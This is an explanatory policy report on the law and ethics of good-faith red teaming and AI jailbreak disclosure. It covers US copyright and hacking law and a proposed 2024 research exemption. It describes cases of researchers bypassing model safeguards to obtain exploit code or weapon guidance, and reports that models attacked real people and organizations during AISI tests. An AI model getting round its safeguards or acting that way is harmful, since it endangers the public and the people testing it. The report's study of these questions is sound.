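# Rules for good-faith adversarial testing of AI when the findings are dangerous

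## Good-faith testing and the problem of dangerous findings

Adversarial testing, or red teaming, means deliberately attacking a system to find its failures before someone malicious does. The term "red teaming" comes from security work, where a red team is a group that an organization authorizes to act as its enemy. AI researchers use the term more loosely. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) applies it to outsiders who test models already on the market, with or without the developer's consent, and who look for a much wider range of problems than break-ins, including hate speech, leaked personal data, copied artwork, and help with weapons.

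Much of this work consists of jailbreaking. A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to produce what its developer trained or set it to refuse. For example, a chatbot should decline to explain how to make a bomb. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a user who wraps a forbidden question in extra text and gets an answer. Developers now also use classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. A narrow jailbreak gets past these defenses for one specific behavior, while a universal jailbreak gets past them for a wide range of behaviors. A universal jailbreak for one company's model may still fail on another's.

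Good faith is the legal standard that separates protected research from abuse. Such a standard is necessary because a researcher and a criminal can type the same words into the same model. They differ in their purpose, their conduct and what they do with the results. The US Justice Department based its 2022 definition of good faith on these differences, but wrote it with security flaws in mind.

### Software flaws and jailbreaks

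Coordinated disclosure means telling the party that can fix a flaw first, and the public later or in part. For example, a researcher who finds a bug in a mail server that lets strangers read other people's messages tells the company that makes the server, then publishes some weeks after the company has written a patch, when customers have had time to install it. The CERT Coordination Center in the United States has taken such reports since 1988, and it coordinates fixes when several vendors share a flaw. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) proposes the same system for AI. Security researchers have long held that defenders gain more from published reports than attackers do, although attackers do sometimes build attacks from them, as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, acknowledges.

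That judgment depends heavily on the patch. A jailbreak study produces a method and a set of outputs, and a patch deals poorly with both. A working recipe for a poison works just as well after the developer has blocked the prompt that produced it. The method may also work on other models whose developers don't know about it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave give no figure for how often jailbreaks transfer between companies' models, but because some may, they ask that bug-bounty contracts let researchers warn every affected developer. Defenses also vary widely. FAR.AI, the safety nonprofit that Gleave leads, tested four leading models under identical conditions for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Two held, and the other two broke for under $300 each.

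Barton-Cooper and Gleave think developers can usually fix a single jailbreak technique, though Google disagrees and says such problems need long-term work across disciplines. The evidence suggests that developers cannot fix jailbreaks in general. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that by December 2025 it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The work was getting harder, though. An expert needed 10 minutes to break one system and more than seven hours to break another released six months later. If a developer has let the public download a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it cannot patch those copies. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it suspects perfect resistance is not currently possible for any provider. One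 reason, according to CNAS, is that a model learns when to refuse from examples, and no model generalizes perfectly from its examples.

The directive in that title followed a jailbreak report. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and researchers at Amazon bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. The US government learned of the report and on June 12 barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the fix, a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests than before. The government lifted the controls on June 30, as Bove also reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week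 government standoff* (2026).

The developer had a fix for this technique within three weeks, though it had some downsides for ordinary users. Anthropic and officials disagreed about how dangerous the finding had been, and there was no agreed scale for settling the question. Officials had treated the jailbreak as a national security problem. Anthropic found that older and weaker models could produce the same exploit demonstration, and concluded that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new.

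### Four moments of possible harm

A jailbreak study can do harm when researchers run the test, produce the output, keep it or publish it, whereas a researcher who studies a mail server on a private machine can hardly hurt anyone before publication.

Testing a model is risky when it can act as well as talk. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI attacked "real people and organizations" during AISI's tests. AISI exists to make AI safer, so its purpose was hardly in doubt, and the danger came from how the tests ran.

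Producing the output can be an offense in itself. In some jurisdictions, a tester who knowingly gets an image generator to produce certain kinds of images may have broken the law, even if they delete the file immediately.

A tester needs some record to show that a finding is real, but a thief could steal an unredacted copy from a laptop or an unread inbox. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed the company now called SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak and attached screenshots, including redacted step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply.

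The most familiar danger is that a tester will publish a powerful jailbreak on social media before the developer has blocked it, letting anyone use it to collect dangerous information. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, so there is an audience for such posts.

A precaution that works at one of these moments can be useless at another. Deleting a file ends the risk of keeping it but doesn't undo the act of producing it. Delaying publication doesn't help an outsider who was already attacked during the test.

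### Information hazards

Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Several of the types he describes apply to storing and spreading the results of jailbreak studies. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea whose details a capable person can work out alone. An attention hazard arises when someone points out an especially potent possibility, even one already public, because an adversary with countless options has trouble knowing which to pursue.

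The dangerous answers that a jailbroken model gives are data in this sense, as is the exact prompt, while a description of the general approach is an idea. Even announcing that a certain model can be jailbroken on a certain subject draws attention to it, and Bostrom notes that proof that something can be done makes others more likely to try. He also warns that clumsy attempts at secrecy often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may infer that the hidden information is valuable.

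Bostrom's definition covers only true information. Models make mistakes, and a weapon recipe that fails is not an information hazard in his sense. AISI measures success by how often a model complies with harmful requests, but cautions that this may not show whether an answer is accurate or whether a novice could use it. To find out, a tester has to show the answer to an expert or try it, and both steps add to the danger.

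A hazardous finding is a test result that could itself help someone do harm, whether it is a method, an output or both. How hazardous it is depends partly on what else is available. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks on which a finding gets the lowest grade if it gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools. The scale also includes a score for how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. This score is zero if finding the technique takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and it reaches its maximum once the technique is public. A tester who publishes therefore makes the flaw more severe, though publishing may still be the right choice. Bostrom catalogued hazards without weighing them against the benefits of information, so his categories help to describe a finding but do not settle whether to release it.

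### A tester's legal exposure

In the United States a tester can get into trouble under several separate bodies of rules.

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Companies can sue over violations, and a willful violation for financial gain can be a crime. There is an exemption for security research, among others, and officials must renew some of the exemptions every three years. The section restricts jailbreaking less than researchers had feared. According to an analysis from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the US Copyright Office took the view in 2024 that using jailbreak prompts, opening new accounts after a ban and bypassing rate limits do not in themselves violate the section. Breaking encryption to test a model for something other than security, such as bias, probably still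 violates it.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against hacking, covers accessing a computer without authorization or beyond what the user is authorized to access. It is unclear whether a paying customer who talks a model into misbehaving has done either. Longpre and colleagues thought that a developer could sue on this ground but called the legal analysis complex. They also point out that OpenAI, in trying to get the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against it dismissed, alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. Many CFAA violations are also crimes. Under the Justice Department's 2022 policy, prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. The policy also may not cover tests for discrimination or toxic output, since those are not obviously security research.

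Terms of service cause more everyday trouble. Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that the terms of popular AI systems prohibited jailbreaking, and that a developer could close a researcher's account or go to court. They knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, an image-generation company, repeatedly suspended an artist who was documenting how its system reproduced existing works. The artist lost the money already paid each time, and the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses. Several of the same researchers reported in Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) that none of the seven developers they had reviewed offered comprehensive protection to outside testers. In mid-2026 Anthropic opened a channel through which anyone can report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 without a confidentiality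 agreement, but Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI still exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programs.

Laws against particular content, by contrast, apply to the material regardless of which system produced it or how the tester gained access. The risk is greatest with image and video generators, and a research purpose may not be a defense. A developer cannot exempt testers from criminal law, and Longpre and colleagues, who want companies to promise not to sue, are clear that such a promise would cover only civil claims.

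Protection under one of these regimes does not give protection under the others. A tester might lose an account after a jailbreak experiment and open a new one to finish the work. In the Copyright Office's view, opening the new account does not by itself violate Section 1201. But it may well break the company's terms, and whether it violates the CFAA remains an open question. If the experiment involves images that are illegal to generate, the tester could win on all three points and still face prosecution.

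### Intent, harm limits and disclosure

Rules on good-faith testing can be compared on three recurring criteria: the tester's intent, the limits the tester sets on harm, and disclosure. All three are harder to apply when the finding is dangerous.

Intent means the purpose of the test, and outsiders have to infer it. Anthropic writes that legitimate and harmful requests in security work differ in who is doing the work and under what authorization. An independent researcher often has no authorization to show, so much depends on who judges their intent. In 2024 both Meta and Anthropic reserved the "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so each company would judge the people who found flaws in its own systems.

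Harm limits are the precautions a tester takes while running a test and handling its results. Under conventional rules, security researchers must stay within the systems they may test, destroy nothing, and stop and delete their copies if they come across other people's data. Those rules are written for dangerous material found by accident. In a jailbreak study, the tester is often trying to get the dangerous answer, because without it they can't prove that the safeguard failed.

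Disclosure covers who hears about the finding, how much they hear and when. Security policies usually ask researchers to keep the details confidential for a fixed period, most often 90 days, which is a sensible time to wait for a patch. If no complete fix is coming, disclosure after 90 days releases a method that still works. Staying silent also has drawbacks. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who, unsure what they may publish, share their results only with close personal contacts, which can leave other developers and the public unaware of the flaw.

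## How US law defines good-faith security research

The working definition of good-faith security research in the United States comes from a copyright regulation, which grew out of two exceptions that Congress wrote into Section 1201 in 1998. In 2022 the Justice Department adapted the regulation's wording to decide which hacking cases to prosecute. In the Copyright Office's view, a jailbreak prompt doesn't by itself violate Section 1201, so someone who tests a chatbot may never need the regulation's exemption. The definition may well still matter to them, because prosecutors, companies and the people who petitioned for an AI exemption in 2024 have all borrowed from it.

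### The exceptions of 1998

Section 1201(g) of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* covers encryption research. It defines this as the work needed to identify and analyze flaws in the encryption on copyrighted works, if the purpose is to advance knowledge of encryption or to help develop encryption products. For example, a researcher who wants to break the encryption on a film disc to see how weak it is must have obtained the disc lawfully, and breaking the encryption must be necessary for the research. The researcher must also make a good-faith effort to get permission beforehand, and may not infringe copyright or break any other law, including the CFAA. The section requires only an effort to get permission, so a refusal doesn't automatically end the project.

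A court then has to consider three factors:

- whether the researcher spread the findings, and if so, whether they did it in a way reasonably calculated to advance encryption technology or in a way that makes it easier to infringe copyright or break another law, for example by invading privacy or breaching security
- whether the researcher is studying, working, trained or experienced in the field
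- whether the researcher gave the copyright owner notice of the findings and documentation of the research, and when

The U.S. Copyright Office, in a report on the exception, called these factors nonexclusive, so a court can add others.

The factor on spreading findings fits a dangerous jailbreak better than the wording of the later exemptions does, because it judges publication by whom it helps. A paper that explains a weakness to specialists would probably count in the researcher's favor, while a ready-made attack posted for anyone to run would probably count against them. But the factor applies only to encryption research, and a jailbreak normally breaks no encryption.

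Section 1201(j) covers security testing. According to Digital Law Online, Congress added it late, in the House-Senate conference, because the encryption exception looked too narrow for some legitimate testing. The conferees were thinking of people who test the protections on their own systems or hire a specialist company to do so. That is probably why the main requirement is authorization from the owner or operator of the computer. Trying to get authorization is not enough. The exception suits a firm that a bank hires to attack its network, but not an academic who probes the same network uninvited.

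Here too, the tester must not infringe copyright or break another law, and a court must consider how they handled the information. One factor is whether they used it solely to promote the security of the computer's owner or operator, or shared it directly with the developer. The other is whether they used or maintained it in a way that doesn't facilitate infringement or another violation of law, including a violation of privacy or a breach of security. Because this factor covers how the information is maintained, a court could count poor storage against a tester who leaves working attack notes on an unprotected server, even if they publish nothing.

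The Copyright Office came to think these exceptions were too restrictive. In a passage quoted in Techdirt's *Copyright Office Realizes The DMCA Fucks With Security Research*, it recommended that Congress consider broadening the definition of security testing, easing the authorization requirement, and either dropping or clarifying the list of factors. The original requirements are still in the statute.

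### The temporary exemption from 2015 to 2024

Independent researchers got more help from the temporary exemptions. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can lift the ban on circumvention for particular classes of work, on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. The Register consults the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. People who want an exemption must show that the ban will more likely than not hinder lawful uses over the next three years.

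Section 1201 bans circumvention and separately bans trafficking in tools for it. The temporary exemptions are a defense only to the first charge, so they are weaker in this respect than the 1998 exceptions. Under those exceptions, an encryption researcher may share tools with collaborators (Section 1201(g)), and a security tester may distribute tools for authorized tests (Section 1201(j)). A researcher who relies on a temporary exemption can break a device's encryption, but the exemption doesn't protect them if they then publish the program that broke it.

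The Librarian of Congress adopted a new exemption for good-faith security research in 2015. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, NTIA had endorsed broad exemptions for security research and vehicle modification, while the Environmental Protection Agency was opposed and the Department of Transportation had substantial reservations. The exemption had many restrictions, which petitioners spent the next six years trying to remove.

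| Rule | What researchers may test | Required setting | Effect of breaking another law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | Consumer devices and voting machines, motorized land vehicles, certain medical implants and their monitors | A controlled environment designed to avoid harm | The researcher loses the exemption |
| 2018 | Programs on any lawfully acquired device, or on a system whose owner or operator authorizes the work | An environment designed to avoid harm | The researcher loses the exemption |
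| 2021 | Same as 2018 | Same as 2018 | The researcher keeps the exemption but may be liable under the other law |
| 2024 | Same as 2018 | Same as 2018 | Same as 2021 |

The 2015 rule also made most researchers wait until 12 months after it took effect to begin circumventing access controls, according to Rapid7's *New DMCA Exemption Is a Positive Step for Security Researchers* (2015). Researchers testing voting machines did not have to wait.

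The TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, led the effort to loosen the rule in 2018 on behalf of the computer scientists Ed Felten and Alex Halderman. In *Section 1201 Security Research Exemption*, the clinic argued that the list of devices left out large systems such as building automation, aircraft electronics and traffic control, although flaws in these could hurt many people. It also objected that the phrase "controlled environment" suggested only laboratory work qualified, when some research has to take place in the field under deliberately uncontrolled conditions, and that the condition about other laws required researchers to know a patchwork of federal and state rules that courts apply unevenly.

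The Acting Register accepted the first argument and recommended dropping the device list. In response to the second, the Acting Register cut the word "controlled" but kept the requirement that the environment be designed to avoid harm. The Acting Register rejected the third argument because they did not believe that a duty to obey other laws was hindering good-faith research. The 2018 rule, using wording from Section 1201(j), also let researchers test a computer, system or network with the authorization of its owner or operator.

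Halderman returned in 2021 with the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, and the technology policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2021), their petition asked the office to delete four limits on the exemption. Two concerned the purpose of the work and the use of the findings, the third required lawful acquisition or authorization, and the fourth was the condition about other laws. HackerOne, which runs bug-bounty programs, supported a change and told the office that nearly two-thirds of hackers had found bugs and chosen not to report them, and that 38% blamed threatening legal language on the organization's website. Industry groups replied that the limits were common-sense ways to confine the exemption to legitimate conduct. The software trade group BSA called them "critical safeguards."

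Only the condition about other laws was removed. It had made protection under one uncertain law depend on compliance with another. Suppose a researcher broke the encryption on a router they owned and, in doing so, contacted the manufacturer's server in a way that might violate the CFAA. Under the 2018 rule, the manufacturer could argue that the researcher also lost the copyright exemption because of the possible CFAA violation, so one act of doubtful legality exposed the researcher to two claims. GitHub's *The Copyright Office expands your security research rights* (2021) made this argument and added that copyright owners had sometimes used the CFAA against activity they disliked. The Justice and Commerce departments supported the deletion, according to Rapid7 (2021), a security company that had proposed it. A warning that other laws may still apply has replaced the condition.

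The Software Freedom Conservancy, which supports free software, wanted the exemption to say explicitly that it covered research into privacy flaws. In 2021, the Register of Copyrights concluded that it already did, because the rule covers any "security flaw or vulnerability" and isn't limited to particular subjects. Researchers may also investigate flaws that the copyright owner intended, such as a manufacturer's choice of a weak default password.

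By 2024 nobody opposed renewing the security exemption. Petitioners cited professors' work on voting machines, smartphones and devices used in finance. In the same proceeding, the Copyright Office refused a separate exemption for research on bias in generative AI, as IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported. The renewed security exemption took effect on October 28, 2024 for three years, so it will need another renewal in the 2027 cycle.

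### The current definition, clause by clause

The current rule, printed in the Federal Register (2024), has no application procedure and no official who certifies researchers, so testers have to decide for themselves whether they qualify before they start. If a copyright owner sues, a court decides later, and in a criminal case a prosecutor decides first. The rule doesn't specify what evidence either should use, so they would have to infer it from each clause.

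Circumvention must be "solely for the purpose of good-faith security research," which means testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw or vulnerability. *Accepted Practices for Good-Faith Security Research* examines whether researchers could adopt practices that would help others distinguish them from attackers. A court would probably look at the tester's notes, their messages to the company and what they did after finding the flaw. A degree or a job in security might help persuade a judge, but unlike Section 1201(g), the rule doesn't mention either.

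The word "solely" is awkward because honest researchers often have mixed motives. A doctoral student who breaks into a device may want a publication and a bounty as well as a fix. Read literally, the rule could exclude that student and most professional researchers. The office can hardly have intended this, since it renewed the exemption on the strength of professors' work. Still, the petitioners tried to have the word removed in 2021 and failed.

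Researchers must also work in "an environment designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public." The word "designed" suggests that a court should look at the precautions rather than the outcome. A careful tester might therefore qualify even if the experiment goes wrong, and causing no harm might not be enough to protect a careless one. The evidence would be the setup, such as whether the tester worked on a spare machine, disconnected it from live systems and used invented data instead of real customers' records.

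That is easy to arrange for a router on a bench. It's harder for a model that runs on its developer's servers, which the tester doesn't control and can't isolate. The tester can still control what they ask for and what the model can do. If the model can only produce text for one person, it can't directly hurt anyone else during the test. If it can browse the web and run code, the tester has to contain it, and containment failed even in AISI's tests.

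The rule also requires the tester to use the resulting information "primarily to promote the security or safety" of the class of devices on which the program operates, or of the people who use those devices. This is more permissive than Section 1201(j), under which a court considers whether the tester used the information solely for the security of one owner or operator, or shared it directly with the developer. Under the current rule, a researcher can warn everyone who owns a certain type of lock, even against the manufacturer's wishes. A court would decide whether the researcher met this requirement by looking at what they did with the findings, including whom they told and how much detail they gave.

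The clause fits jailbreaks badly. If someone gets a model to give instructions for making a nerve agent, most of the people endangered are not users of the model, and the servers it runs on are not in danger. The tester could reasonably argue that reporting the jailbreak to the developer makes the service safer for everyone, but the clause mentions only devices and their users. The rule protects the wider public only in the clause about the test environment, so a court could find that the test itself was carried out properly and then have no obvious basis for considering whether publishing the findings harmed the public.

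To meet the last requirement, which concerns access, the researcher must either work on a lawfully acquired device or machine on which the program operates, or have authorization from the owner or operator of someone else's system. A receipt would usually be enough to prove lawful acquisition, and a written agreement would usually prove authorization. Someone who downloads a model's weights and runs them on their own computer can meet the requirement without authorization, but someone who attacks a model over the internet needs it, because buying a subscription doesn't mean acquiring the developer's servers.

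Whether testers have authorization is then hard to determine. A subscriber has permission to use the service, but the terms of service may prohibit jailbreaking. The developer could argue that it authorized only ordinary use. The tester could reply that the rule requires authorization to work on the computer, which they had, and that the terms are a matter of contract. A company that publishes a policy inviting outside tests removes much of the doubt about tests that fall within the policy, so on this point the developer has considerable power to decide whether the tester acted in good faith.

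### The Justice Department's charging policy

In May 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors for the first time not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The instruction is in the *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* chapter of the Justice Manual, the department's handbook for its lawyers. It says prosecutors should decline a case if the available evidence shows that the defendant's conduct was good-faith security research and that the defendant intended it as such. The policy therefore doesn't cover reckless testing done with good intentions, or careful testing by someone who plans to profit from the flaw.

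The policy refers prosecutors to the Register's 2021 definition but states it in slightly different words, which suit hacking cases better than copyright cases. The defendant must have accessed "a computer" instead of a computer program. They must have worked in "a manner designed to avoid any harm," so the test covers their behavior as well as the place where they worked. The findings can promote the safety of online services as well as devices and machines, which includes a chatbot that people reach through a website. The policy also omits the requirement of lawful acquisition or authorization. That requirement would make little sense here, since a person with full authorization to access a computer has usually not violated the CFAA.

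The Justice Department's policy gives extortion as its example of bad faith. Prosecutors can charge someone who looks for security holes in order to extort the owners of the devices, even if that person calls the work "research." This is an easy case because a demand for money reveals the purpose. The policy gives no example of a researcher who honestly wants to improve safety and publishes something dangerous. Prosecutors with a doubtful case can ask the department's Computer Crime and Intellectual Property Section (CCIPS) for advice. According to SC Magazine's *The (still) unanswered questions around the CFAA and ‘good faith’ security research*, the government still had work to do in 2022 on defining good faith.

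Other parts of the policy probably help jailbreak testers more than the definition does. They bar prosecutors from charging someone with exceeding authorized access merely for violating the terms of service of a website open to the general public, including one with paid registration. Prosecutors can bring such a charge only if the computer's owner has used code or configuration to divide it into areas, such as files or user accounts, and the defendant knowingly entered an area that was closed to them. A tester who stays in their own account and gets the model to write a forbidden answer hasn't obviously entered a closed area, but the legal risk is much greater if a jailbreak exposes another customer's conversations.

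Despite this protection, the department will treat access as unauthorized once a company has expressly revoked authorization, for example in a clear cease-and-desist letter that the person received and understood. The policy doesn't specify whether an automatic suspension notice is clear enough. A researcher who opens a new account after a suspension might therefore have to rely on the good-faith exception to avoid a CFAA charge.

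A more dangerous finding gives a prosecutor more reasons to look closely. The instruction to decline prosecution of good-faith research is the last of eight factors in the Justice Department's charging policy. The others include threats to national security and to public health and safety, a risk of bodily harm, and whether the activity involves a novel technique or a new area of crime that calls for deterrence. If a tester clearly acted in good faith, the instruction should settle the matter. If that is unclear, several of the other factors will favor prosecution more strongly for a study of biological weapons than for a study of doorbell security. Cases that affect national security also need extra consultation or approval inside the department.

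All federal prosecutors must follow the Department of Justice's 2022 policy on charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. They must consult the department's Computer Crime and Intellectual Property Section before charging anyone under the Act, and must inform the Deputy Attorney General if they want to go ahead against the section's recommendation. But the policy is an internal instruction. Under its closing paragraph, it creates no right enforceable in court against the United States, so a defendant can't get a case dismissed by showing that a prosecutor misread it.

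The Justice Department's charging policy for the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) directs only its own prosecutors, so private companies can still sue researchers. A researcher with a modest income may have more to fear from a large company's lawyers than from a prosecutor. EFF's *DOJ's New CFAA Policy Is a Good Start* (2022) complained that the policy did nothing to reduce the risk of overbroad civil suits and left state anti-hacking laws untouched, some of which are broader than the CFAA. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy* found it unclear whether the department would approach cases differently, and the department said it had never been interested in prosecuting good-faith research.

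### The request to cover AI testing

In April 2024, HackerOne wrote to Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco and two other officials about a potential gap in the Justice Department's charging policy for people who test AI for harms such as bias and misinformation. In the letter, *Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA* (2024), HackerOne asked the department to extend the policy to good-faith AI testing for non-security harms, encourage government and industry to agree on how such testing should work, and adapt the existing legal arrangements for sharing cybersecurity information so that they also cover the trustworthiness of AI.

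The day before, the head of CCIPS had written to the Copyright Office in support of the proposed copyright exemption for AI research. HackerOne thanked the Justice Department for that support and suggested that its CFAA policy should also cover such research.

The Justice Department hasn't updated its policy on good-faith security research to address AI. In May 2026 the Justice Manual still carried the policy with its May 2022 date and the same wording on good faith, and it didn't mention AI. The department has moved its 2022 press release to an archive of old material, but it hasn't withdrawn the policy. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* also treated the policy as current in 2026. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, who signed the letter, told CyberScoop that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research."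 Without further guidance from the department, HackerOne asked companies to promise protection themselves.

Jailbreaking a model to get dangerous information resembles ordinary security research more than bias testing does, because the tester defeats a safeguard the developer built. The Register's broad reading of "security flaw or vulnerability" in the privacy dispute supports treating it as security research. But the Justice Department says it enforces the CFAA to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information in people's systems, and a model that gives one user a recipe for poison has leaked no private records, altered no files and kept running normally. This makes the study harder to call security research, though it also gives prosecutors less reason to bring a hacking case. The testers at greatest legal risk are probably those who do something that looks like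 hacking, such as returning after a clear ban, to study a harm that doesn't look like a security flaw.

### No deadline and no rule for dangerous results

Neither the copyright exemption nor the charging policy requires a researcher to tell the company about a flaw or to wait a set time before publishing. Section 1201(g), by contrast, requires a court to consider whether and when the researcher notified the copyright owner. Under the newer texts, timing can matter only indirectly, as evidence of whether the researcher used the information to promote security or safety. A researcher who publishes a jailbreak an hour after finding it could say that users needed an immediate warning, and one who waits a year could say that the developer needed time. A court or prosecutor would have to judge both claims without a standard period to compare them with.

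The rules on keeping results have weakened at each step. In 1998 Congress told courts to consider whether a security tester had kept the results in a way that could facilitate a security breach, a privacy violation or another offense. The current exemption says only that researchers may not use or keep the results in a way that facilitates copyright infringement. The Justice Department's definition omits even the copyright limit. A tester who keeps a working recipe for a chemical weapon in an unencrypted folder breaks no explicit storage rule in either of the newer texts, although a prosecutor could treat this as a sign that the tester hadn't tried to avoid harm.

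The copyright rule is narrow partly because copyright officials wrote it. In 2024, opponents of an exemption for repairing medical devices argued that it would undermine federal safety standards. The Register of Copyrights replied that the office generally doesn't consider other regulatory schemes, because the proceeding focuses on copyright. So a copyright official has little reason to write rules for storing weapons information. The Justice Department had more reason to consider public danger, but it started from the copyright rule's wording.

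Companies that adopt the definition can add requirements it lacks. IBM's safe harbor policy (2025) copies the federal wording almost exactly, but also requires researchers to notify IBM as soon as possible and give it a reasonable time to fix the problem, with IBM deciding what is reasonable. IBM recommends that they wait until at least 30 days after a fix is publicly available. Researchers must stop testing and notify IBM as soon as they show that a flaw exists or come across sensitive data, and they must show the data to nobody else.

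These additions work well for a flaw in a server, but they would work less well for a jailbreak that IBM could not fully fix, because a waiting period that starts with the fix might never start. Also, the sensitive data IBM has in mind consists of personal details, financial information and trade secrets, and instructions for making a poison may contain none of these. A tester who got such instructions from a model would have to report the flaw promptly, but the policy's ban on sharing sensitive data would not clearly cover the instructions.

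## The 2024 proposal for an AI research exemption

The security exemption covers research into a "security flaw or vulnerability," which may not include discrimination by a chatbot. In the rulemaking that ended in October 2024, researchers and companies asked the Copyright Office for a separate exemption for AI research. They took most of its wording from the security exemption and added no rule for results that are dangerous to keep or publish. The Register of Copyrights recommended refusing it, mainly because she didn't think Section 1201 was holding the researchers back.

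### From bias to trustworthiness

The request began when Jonathan Weiss, founder of the IT consulting firm Chinnu, petitioned for permission to bypass access controls on generative AI models to research their biases, with appropriate measures to prevent misuse. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, he proposed no regulatory text and didn't take part in the public hearing, so other people wrote most of what the office considered.

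The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that works on the law of security research, argued that the exemption should cover other harmful outputs as well as bias. HackerOne and a policy firm called OpenPolicy agreed, and Weiss endorsed the change in a later comment that mentioned copyright infringement, synthetic content and sexual imagery. The council and OpenPolicy also wanted the exemption to cover all AI systems, not just generative ones. Weiss told FedScoop (*Senate Democrat pushes for expansion to copyright act to include generative AI*) that he didn't care whether the office created a new exemption or expanded the old one, as long as it protected good-faith research.

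A group of academics represented by Kevin Klyman and Shayne Longpre joined at the reply stage. Longpre had led the 2024 safe harbor paper. The group attached an open letter in which more than 350 researchers and other professionals warned that fear of legal reprisals was discouraging independent work.

The council's first draft covered "good-faith AI alignment research." Alignment generally means keeping an AI system's behavior consistent with human values or social norms. The academics preferred "trustworthiness," which they considered more common and more broadly defined, and the council adopted it. Harley Geiger, the council's coordinator, said at the hearing that either word could have worked, but that "trustworthiness" had more support in technical standards, including the risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NTIA (2024) also used the new term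 for the proposal in its letter to the office.

The standards define trustworthiness broadly enough to include reliability, which let Geiger fit copyright infringement into the proposal. If an image generator copies films when its developer didn't intend it to, the system isn't working correctly, so a researcher who demonstrates the copying has found a reliability problem. By the same reasoning, a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a poison would be a reliability problem too.

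### The wording beside the security exemption

The council's final text is in an addendum to Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers' *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), an August 20 letter summarizing an August 14 meeting with the office.

| Clause | Security exemption | Proposed AI exemption |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Devices the tester has acquired | Any lawfully acquired device or machine on which the program operates | A lawfully acquired device or machine on which an AI system operates |
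| Other people's systems | The owner or operator must authorize the work | Same |
| Purpose | Solely good-faith security research | Solely good-faith AI trustworthiness research |
| Permitted work | Testing, investigating or correcting a security flaw or vulnerability | Testing or investigating bias, discrimination, infringement or harmful outputs in an AI system |
| Conditions of the test | An environment designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public | Same |
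| Use of the findings | Primarily to promote the security or safety of that class of devices or their users | Primarily to promote the trustworthiness of the AI system |
| Use and storage | Not in a way that facilitates copyright infringement | Same |
| Other laws | The tester may still be liable under them | Same |

The change in permitted work would have helped jailbreak testers most. Under the security exemption, they have to argue that a model has a security flaw if it explains nerve agents. Under the proposal, they would only have had to show that they were investigating harmful outputs. The council didn't define "harmful outputs." David Taylor, counsel for the body that licenses DVD copy protection, complained at the hearing that earlier petitioners had given examples of the harm they meant and that the current petitioners had not.

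The clause on other people's systems fitted the researchers' situation poorly, as the Register also noticed. The clause required authorization from the owner or operator, but most of the researchers wanted to test chatbots that run on a company's servers, often against the company's wishes.

The proposal's clause on findings also suits a flaw in one product better than a method that works on several. The security exemption's clause mentions devices and the people who use them, while the proposal's mentions only "the AI system." A tester who reports a jailbreak to the developer clearly promotes the trustworthiness of that system. If the same prompt also works on a rival's model and the tester warns the rival, that promotes the trustworthiness of a different system, which a strict reading of the clause might not count. A court would probably read it more generously.

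OpenPolicy wanted to remove the word "solely" because researchers can have mixed motives, but Geiger was content to keep it. He recalled at the hearing that the office had explained in the 2021 proceeding that publishing an academic paper or doing the research as part of a job is compatible with "solely." If he was right, a tester wouldn't lose protection merely by publishing.

### Keeping and publishing harmful outputs

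The proposal explicitly limits keeping or publishing harmful outputs only where doing so would facilitate copyright infringement. As under the security exemption, a tester could store a weapon recipe carelessly without breaking that limit. The clause on the test "environment" applies to the testing itself. A copyright owner might argue that the environment includes the place where the tester saves the results, but that argument gets weaker once the test is over.

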